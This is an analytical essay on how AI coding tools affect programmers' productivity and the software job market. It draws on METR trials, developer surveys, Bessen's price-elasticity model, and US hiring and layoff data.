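The best-known measurement of AI's effect on programmers is a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

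That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a larger trial with 57 developers, including ten from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The developers could use the latest tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

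METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some wouldn't join the trial, and 30–50% of those who did said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours and two of them to 2 hours, so it saves 24 hours out of 100. If the developer leaves the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR concluded that the trial gave only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up had become, and began redesigning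 the trial.

Surveys produce much higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how they use AI. Half regularly used Claude Code. Respondents reported a median speedup of 3x, but a median increase in the *value* of their work of only 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR phrased the question.

The speedup on a task can overstate the value gained, because people take on different work when it takes less time. If an agent takes an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a researcher a week, the researcher has worked about 40 times as fast on that task. But a researcher who would never have spent a week on the dashboard has gained only the value of the dashboard.

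There are good reasons to discount the answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know how badly the first trial's developers judged their speed, reported the smallest gains in value. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in the first trial. The two findings could both be right, since they cover different people doing different work, but the contrast is another reason to doubt the estimates.

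In 1995 Brooks wrote that he would believe in a silver bullet when an independent user reported "a tenfold improvement in software productivity". Seven of METR's respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could see public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It thought agents were probably doing an impressive amount of productive work for a third respondent, though more in quantity than in value.

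### More code and a few more releases

Data from companies and code-sharing sites cover many more people but lack random assignment. Narayanan and Kapoor report a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub which found that agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. If releases fairly measure finished work, eliminating coding time would produce a 30% gain when coding takes up about 23% of the work, which is within the range from the time-use studies. But both figures are rough, because a release can contain one new feature or twenty, and agents may use more lines than people to do the same job.

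The same study looked separately at mobile apps and found that people didn't use the resulting apps any more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that apps compete for limited attention, whereas businesses still have many processes that new software could take over.

CircleCI, a company whose service tests and releases code for other firms, reported in 2026 that most teams delivered little or no more than before. Only 70.8% of runs on the main version of their code succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years and below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. For a team that makes five changes a day, a drop from 90% to 70% means 1.5 failures a day instead of 0.5. If each failure takes an hour to repair, the team spends about 250 more hours a year on repairs. Bennett cites these figures along with a survey by DORA, a Google research group, that found that teams using AI delivered more but their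 releases failed more often.

These patterns fit Brooks's argument, because testing and repair seem to have taken up much of the time saved on coding. They don't prove that AI caused the failures, because other things also changed between the years compared. Most of the data also predate the strongest current models.

Developers also use agents to understand code, though. In SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between agents and open-source developers, 19% of requests aimed at understanding existing code and 13% at producing new code. The developers kept only 44% of the code that the agents wrote. They had volunteered to record their conversations, so others may work differently. But a tool that explains code can save time that a time-use study wouldn't count as coding.

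### Two AI companies with different results

Engineers at AI companies can use new models before anyone else. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. The company also reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its progress on AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different result for Anthropic, estimating that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't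 have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace would have reached 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. To do that only by saving work, AI would have had to save at least 40% of it. If coding took 30% of the time, automating all the coding would have saved at most 30%, so AI was probably helping with more than writing code. This comparison is loose because research also depends on computing power and good ideas, and a better idea can speed up progress without saving any work.

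The evidence for the doubling is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

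The two reports measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind's 88% is the share of changes that involved a person, and it doesn't show how much time people spent on them. Suppose 100 changes used to take a person ten hours each, and agents now make 12 of them alone. If the other 88 each need an hour of a person's time, the total falls from 1,000 hours to 88. If they each need eight hours, it falls only to 704.

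But DeepMind also said that its overall progress hadn't sped up, and the two companies do seem to differ on this. Coding speed may not have been what limited DeepMind, or Anthropic may have used AI for more of its research. DeepMind's position also shifted within weeks. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new AI a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. More frequent releases could fit the October report if each brought a smaller improvement, but his claim that AI was a major factor in the improvements themselves is harder to reconcile with it.

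### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor replace Brooks's two categories with three layers of work. People *decide* what to build, *execute* the plan by designing and coding it, and *deliver* the result, which includes testing, integrating and maintaining it. A programmer may move among these layers many times in a day, so they aren't stages. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has already compressed most of the execution, and that better models alone won't automate the rest.

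They argue that deciding requires knowledge of users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law. They accept that AI will take over some of these decisions. But they expect people to move on to harder ones, because once every firm can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any firm an advantage. They see no end to this, since software keeps getting more complex.

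They think delivering software is hard to automate because a team has to answer for what it ships. Today's agents are too unreliable for a team to release critical software without testing and understanding it. Even if agents became reliable, society could choose to keep people accountable through laws and professional norms. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

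Fortune (2026) described a slide from one of Narayanan's talks that showed this as two hamburgers. In the one with AI, the patty, which stood for execution, was much thinner, and the buns, which stood for deciding and delivering, were bigger. Deciding and delivering would take up a larger share of the time even if nobody spent an extra hour on them. If a project has 35 hours of deciding, 30 of executing and 35 of delivering, tenfold faster execution raises the share of the other two from 70% to 96%. The hours spent on them would grow only if something else changed, such as people having more code to check.

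The argument about accountability shows that a person has to answer for the software, but not how much time that takes. A crane operator is responsible for moving loads that once needed a gang of workers. Similarly, an engineer who approves a change after spending ten minutes on an agent's test report is as accountable as one who reads the code for five hours.

In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand". Ewerlöf thinks people can skip reading the code of prototypes, personal tools and throwaway scripts, but not of software for hospitals, banks or power plants, where maintenance, security and reliability make up most of the cost. This is a sensible rule as long as agents make mistakes that tests miss. But managers are already responsible for work they couldn't do themselves. They depend on good checks and on somebody who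 can repair the system, and agents may come to do more of the checking and repairs.

The argument about competition also has a gap, because it assumes that people will make the remaining decisions better than AI does. If a model became better than people at choosing which features to build, a firm that left the choice to people would lose customers to one that didn't. So whether models can automate these decisions does depend on how good they become, except when a decision depends on what a particular person wants. For example, the firm's owner has the final say on whether "last month's" refers to the issue date, though answering takes the owner only a few seconds.

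### Could agents take over the whole cycle?

Some people expect agents to do the whole job, from talking to users and writing requirements to building, testing and releasing the program and responding when it breaks. Each activity produces records that a model can learn from, and agents already attempt most of them. On this view, the deciding and delivering layers seem hard to automate only because automation reached coding first. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

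Paxton mostly agrees with this position. He expects AI to write more and more of the design documents too, until a person can state a high-level goal and accept the finished product. His rule of thumb is to assume that an agent can solve any perfectly described problem. But he thinks agents still need help judging which problems are worth solving and struggle with taste, meaning the ability to tell what is good. He attributes this partly to their training on problems with clear objectives, which most real-world problems lack.

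The experiments on incomplete requests support that reservation. Even with the better method that Fang and colleagues tested, an agent left most of the useful questions unasked. A team that let such an agent run the whole cycle would get its programs quickly, but some of them would solve the wrong problem. Newer models may ask better questions, and a simple way to test whether this matters in practice is to compare the growth in code with the growth in releases that users keep. If agents really take over deciding and delivering, those releases should start to grow nearly as fast as the amount of code.

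## What has happened to the jobs of software engineers, and why?

The United States had more software developers in 2025 than before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But US companies now hire fewer than half as many software engineers a year as at the 2022 peak, and early-career engineers have lost the most. AI could have contributed to both trends, because a tool that saves labour also makes software cheaper, so customers may want more of it.

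### How saving labour can create jobs

Economists call the strength of that response the *price elasticity of demand*. If the elasticity is 2, buyers purchase about 2% more when the price falls by 1%, and if it is 0.5, they purchase about 0.5% more.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses the price elasticity of demand, ε, to work out when a new technology adds jobs to an industry. In a competitive market, a 1% rise in output per worker lowers the price by about 1%, which raises the quantity sold by about ε%. Each unit also takes about 1% less labor, so employment changes by roughly (ε − 1)%. It grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if ε is below 1.

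In an earlier example, tenfold faster coding cut a project from 100 hours to 73. Suppose all software now takes 0.73 times as much labour, its price falls to match, and ε stays constant. Buyers then purchase 0.73^(−ε) times as much software, and employment changes by a factor of 0.73^(1 − ε):

| Price elasticity | Software bought | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.17 times as much | 0.85 times |
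| 1 | 1.37 times as much | unchanged |
| 2 | 1.88 times as much | 1.37 times |

This sum leaves out a lot. Firms may keep part of the saving as profit instead of cutting prices, and customers may need years to find uses for cheaper software. New tasks, such as supervising agents, add labour. The sum is also based on engineers doing all the work. If the owner of the firm with the unpaid invoices builds a program with an agent, the amount of software grows without adding an engineering job.

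The elasticity of demand also changes over time. Over the nineteenth century, the hourly output of American cotton workers rose nearly thirtyfold. But people bought a hundred times as much cloth, partly because population and incomes were growing, so the mills needed more than three times the labour. Later gains in productivity destroyed jobs. Mills weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of the later losses.

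Bessen's explanation is that people buy a product for its most valuable uses first. When cloth was expensive, a family might buy one set of clothes per person. As cloth got cheaper, they bought more clothes and then curtains, but eventually further price cuts hardly increased sales. Bessen's estimates of the elasticity of demand, which he calls very rough, fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

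Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is nowhere near saturated. They contrast it with food, since people can eat only so much, and note that a modern car contains about a hundred million lines of code. They call demand for software highly elastic but don't give a figure. As described earlier, the number of mobile apps grew without an increase in how much people used them, which suggests that parts of the market may already be close to saturated.

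### Jobs, vacancies and pay

According to Laurie Voss's *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* (2026), the official US count of software developers rose 10%, from 1.53 million in May 2022 to 1.69 million in May 2025. This count excludes the self-employed. Developers also made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, according to Lemire's *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026).

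Related occupations did less well. The table combines Voss's percentages with the official counts in Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026):

| Occupation in the United States | Jobs, May 2025 | Change in a year | Jobs gained or lost (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | +2% | +33,000 |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | −16% | −18,000 |
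| Software testers | 186,740 | −6.5% | −13,000 |
| Web developers | 70,190 | −11% | −9,000 |
| Systems analysts | 519,530 | +4.4% | +22,000 |
| Data scientists | 262,440 | +12% | +28,000 |

The total for the first four rows was roughly level, and it grew only with analysts and data scientists included. Some of these changes may again reflect employers giving the same work a different title.

Vacancies fell much further than employment and have partly recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, reports that US advertisements for software developers rose almost 15% between February 2025 and the summer of 2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell 7%. Developer advertisements were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in developer advertisements in the year to May 2026. Software's share of all advertisements was also rising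 in most of the large developed economies that Indeed studied, but not in Germany or France.

The recovery may already have slowed. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that engineering vacancies at over 9,000 technology companies worldwide grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but only 2.5% in the year to November 2026. Separate data show that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak.

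Employment can grow while hiring falls if fewer people leave. A firm with 100 engineers that loses 20 and hires 22 grows by two. If only 8 leave the next year, it can grow by two again by hiring 10, which leaves far fewer openings for newcomers.

Rachitsky also finds that vacancies rose 44% after January 2024 while hiring fell 17%, and infers that good engineers have become harder to find. Alternatively, employers may be advertising more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. Some research suggests AI encourages this by making advertisements easier to write.

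Pay has changed little. Lemire puts US developers' average pay at about $148,000, up slightly. Advertised pay for software jobs rose 2.1% in the year to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Average pay can also rise because firms employ fewer juniors. If a firm pays 10 juniors $90,000 each and 90 seniors $155,000 each, losing five of the juniors raises its average by 2% without anybody getting a raise.

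### Why the young have lost most

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

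This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay hardly changed. Employment fell most where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or growing where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

Voss read the figures for software developers alone off a chart in an earlier version of the study. Developers aged 22–25 were also down 19%, this time from their own peak in late 2022, while those aged 41–49 were up 14%. Voss estimates that the youngest group makes up about 8% of all developers, so its loss lowers the total by about 1.5%, which growth among older developers more than offsets. National averages can therefore look healthy even while Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) describes a difficult market for graduates.

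Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. In a 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the same researchers add that estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the method of calculation.

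Raymond and Dillon come closer to measuring cause and effect. They studied 5,425 large firms that used GitHub to manage their code. Each firm's contract came up for review on a date set before GitHub began selling Copilot to companies in January 2023. GitHub could use the review to sell Copilot, so firms with early reviews tended to adopt it earlier, for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans.

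A year after a review, adoption was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and the logarithm of technical hiring was 0.087 lower, a fall of about 8%. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the firms that adopted because of the review account for the whole fall:

−0.087 / 0.193 ≈ −0.45, and e^(−0.45) ≈ 0.64.

So Copilot cut technical hiring at those firms by about 36%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell about 45%, while hiring of juniors who run servers and networks, and write less code, didn't measurably change. Departures didn't change either. Simply comparing employment before and after adoption would have been misleading, because the firms were already growing and employed 1.8% more software engineers after adopting Copilot.

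The estimates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 3% to 65% for all technical hiring and 1% to 85% for junior engineers. The researchers found no detectable effect on the number of technical staff after a year. People these firms didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere. The effects date from 2023 and 2024, before most firms had coding agents, so they may be quite different now.

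Evidence from outside the United States is mixed. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in Britain. Voss cites a 2025 study of Danish payroll records that ruled out overall effects on employment larger than about 1%, though losses among juniors may not show up in an average.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

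Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which made it harder to fund projects that would pay off only years later. Many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) shows that software vacancies more than doubled by 2022 and then fell faster than those in other fields, to 35% below their 2020 level by February 2025. The fall began before ChatGPT came out. An Indeed economist quoted by CIO Dive blames part of it on overstaffing from the pandemic hiring.

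In the same year, a change to Section 174 of the US tax code began requiring firms to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad. A firm that sold $1 million of software and paid $1 million to its US developers had no profit, but could deduct only $100,000 in the first year. It owed 21% tax on the other $900,000, which came to $189,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction for US work in July 2025, which may have helped vacancies recover.

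Voss argues that none of these causes explains why the losses fell on young workers while older colleagues did well. But a hiring freeze from any cause hurts newcomers most, because people who already have jobs keep them. In Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes young people's trouble to a general "low-hire, low-fire" market. Brynjolfsson answers that the effect isn't going away, but a sluggish market could also last a long time.

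The comparisons between occupations are a better answer to Slok. A general hiring freeze should hurt young people in exposed and less exposed jobs alike. A freeze limited to technology could produce a gap between them, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find one even when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The gap also remained when they allowed for interest rates, remote work and outsourcing, and it kept widening after rates had peaked. Nor would higher rates or taxes obviously lead the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study to hire fewer junior programmers but as many junior network staff as before.

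Offshoring is harder to rule out for software, since a firm can send routine coding abroad more easily than work that requires daily contact with customers. But the less favourable tax treatment of foreign work should have discouraged this.

Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* reports that a coding school saw jobs become just as scarce in industries that banned AI tools, such as finance. This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI didn't cause the scarcity, because engineers who can't find work at firms that use AI will also apply to banks. The most likely explanation is that over-hiring and interest rates caused most of the early fall in vacancies, and that AI has since reduced firms' need for beginners who mainly write code.

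### Layoffs blamed on AI

In February 2026, Block, which makes the payment service Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder said AI had made smaller teams possible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap's chief executive also cited AI when the company laid off about 1,000 people in April, after an investor had campaigned for lower costs. When Intuit announced 3,000 cuts in May, the press blamed AI, but the chief executive said none of the cuts had to do with AI.

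Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern in every such story they examined. They also cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than money trouble. In another survey, of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using.

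Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that report mass layoffs whether AI contributed to them. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none said AI had contributed. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had said so, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off across the state.

These filings are good evidence against a wave of openly AI-driven mass layoffs, but they can miss a lot:

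- They don't record people whom a firm decides not to hire. Collie (2026) notes that when Meta announced 8,000 layoffs, it also cancelled 6,000 open positions.
- Small cuts spread over several months may never require a notice.
- A firm has reasons to talk about AI to investors and to keep quiet about it to a government office that might want to regulate it.
- Managers may not know how much AI contributed to a decision that also involved costs and falling sales.

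Narayanan and Kapoor accept the first point. Dismissing experienced staff is expensive and loses their knowledge of the firm. A firm avoids both problems if it shrinks by not replacing people who leave. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists which found that employment of software engineers has kept growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. In an occupation of 1.7 million people, that is around 50,000 jobs a year that were never created. The study excludes the self-employed, so some of the people who would have held those jobs may be working for themselves.

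### Who writes software now?

Professional engineers increasingly direct AI agents. According to Collie, Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. In *From Stonemasons to Carpenters* (2026), Michael Hilton compares the change to one in bridge building. Masons once laid a bridge's stones by hand, but Hilton's grandfather, a carpenter, built wooden moulds for concrete. In this comparison, engineers now build moulds in the form of tests, documentation and other constraints on the code.

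People in other jobs write software too. Voss cites figures from two companies whose tools build programs from plain-language requests. Vercel says 63% of people who use such tools aren't developers, and Lovable says the same of 60% of its own users. Both companies profit from the impression that anyone can use their products, and some of these users may not finish the projects they start. Publishing an iPhone app takes more effort, because it requires a $99 fee and Apple's approval. New submissions fell every year from 2016 to 2024, then rose 24% in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 80% higher than a year earlier.

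In labour statistics, a marketing manager who builds a program this way still counts as a marketing manager. The same was true of the millions of people who programmed spreadsheets, and they didn't replace professional programmers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is unlikely to happen this time. They distinguish *vibe coding*, in which a person accepts an agent's work without reviewing it, from engineers' supervised use of agents. In the collection of conversations with agents described earlier, vibe coding introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. Software that stores a dentist's patient records needs to be secure, though an amateur's recipe organiser may not.

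Such software can also create work for engineers. Collie runs a 50-person consulting firm that hired its first software developer in January 2026 and a second in April. This is only one firm, but it is consistent with elastic demand, in which small companies start paying for custom software once they can afford it.

### Forecasts for the occupation

In early 2025, Voss's *AI's effects on programming jobs* predicted that AI would create many more programmers. Voss now thinks the forecast was right about how many people would make software but wrong about their job titles. But if everyone who builds an app counts as a developer, the forecast can come true while the profession shrinks.

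Voss (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, predicts more specifically that in the next ten years engineers will mostly work out what customers want, define what counts as good, and make programs pleasant to use. Voss calls this job *product engineering*, and is least sure that making programs pleasant to use will remain a human task. Voss assumes that agents will write, review, maintain, release and scale software, and that there is no practical limit to how much software people want.

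Employers haven't clearly started to combine the jobs of deciding what to build and writing the code. *Product managers* already decide what a product should do, usually without writing code. Rachitsky reports that product manager vacancies have grown 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers, and that product managers' share of hiring in the main product roles rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%. This supports Voss's view that deciding what to build is becoming more valuable, but firms seem to be hiring separate people for that work.

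The assumption of unlimited demand is also doubtful. Developers' high pay, which Voss cites as evidence for it, shows only that they are scarce relative to today's demand. Demand for cloth and cars also seemed unlimited when most people couldn't afford them. The remaining tasks may also be automated. Voss hasn't seen anyone use an agent to decide what to build, but the question-asking tools described earlier already do a small part of that work.

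Voss also worries about where senior engineers will come from if nobody hires juniors, who used to learn by writing mediocre code that a senior corrected. Employers disagree about what to do. IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring and giving juniors more contact with customers, while Salesforce hired no engineers in its last fiscal year.

The official forecasts are mildly optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that computer and mathematical jobs will grow 7.3% between 2025 and 2035, twice as fast as all jobs. Within that group, the bureau expects the number of computer programmers to fall 7.3%, according to Wagedex, a site that republishes the figures. Their number had just fallen 16% in one year. The bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress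 is much faster.

### Will it turn out as it did after compilers?

Compilers also took over the part of programming that beginners and clerical staff did, and the number of programmers then grew for decades. When FORTRAN arrived in 1957, there were very few programmers and most organisations that could have used software had none, so demand was probably very elastic, in Bessen's terms. The industry is now much larger and has already met many of the most valuable needs, so the same saving in labour may create fewer jobs.

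The parallel with compilers could also fail if agents improve too quickly. Suppose the elasticity is 2, so that cutting the labour needed for each piece of software to 0.73 of its old level eventually raises demand by 88% and employment by 37%. If customers order only a quarter of the extra software in the first year, they buy 1.22 times as much as before and employment falls to 0.89 of its old level. Compilers improved over decades, which gave customers time to find new uses for software. If agents keep getting better each year before demand catches up, employment could fall for a long time even though demand is elastic.

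The other difference is that a compiler needed a person to write a program for it. Bessen found that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had eliminated only one by 2010, elevator operator. In the other occupations it affected, it took over some tasks and left others, so demand still determined how many people worked in them. If an agent learned to notice every question like which date to use for the invoices, and to ask the firm's owner, people might want a hundred times as much software without needing more engineers.
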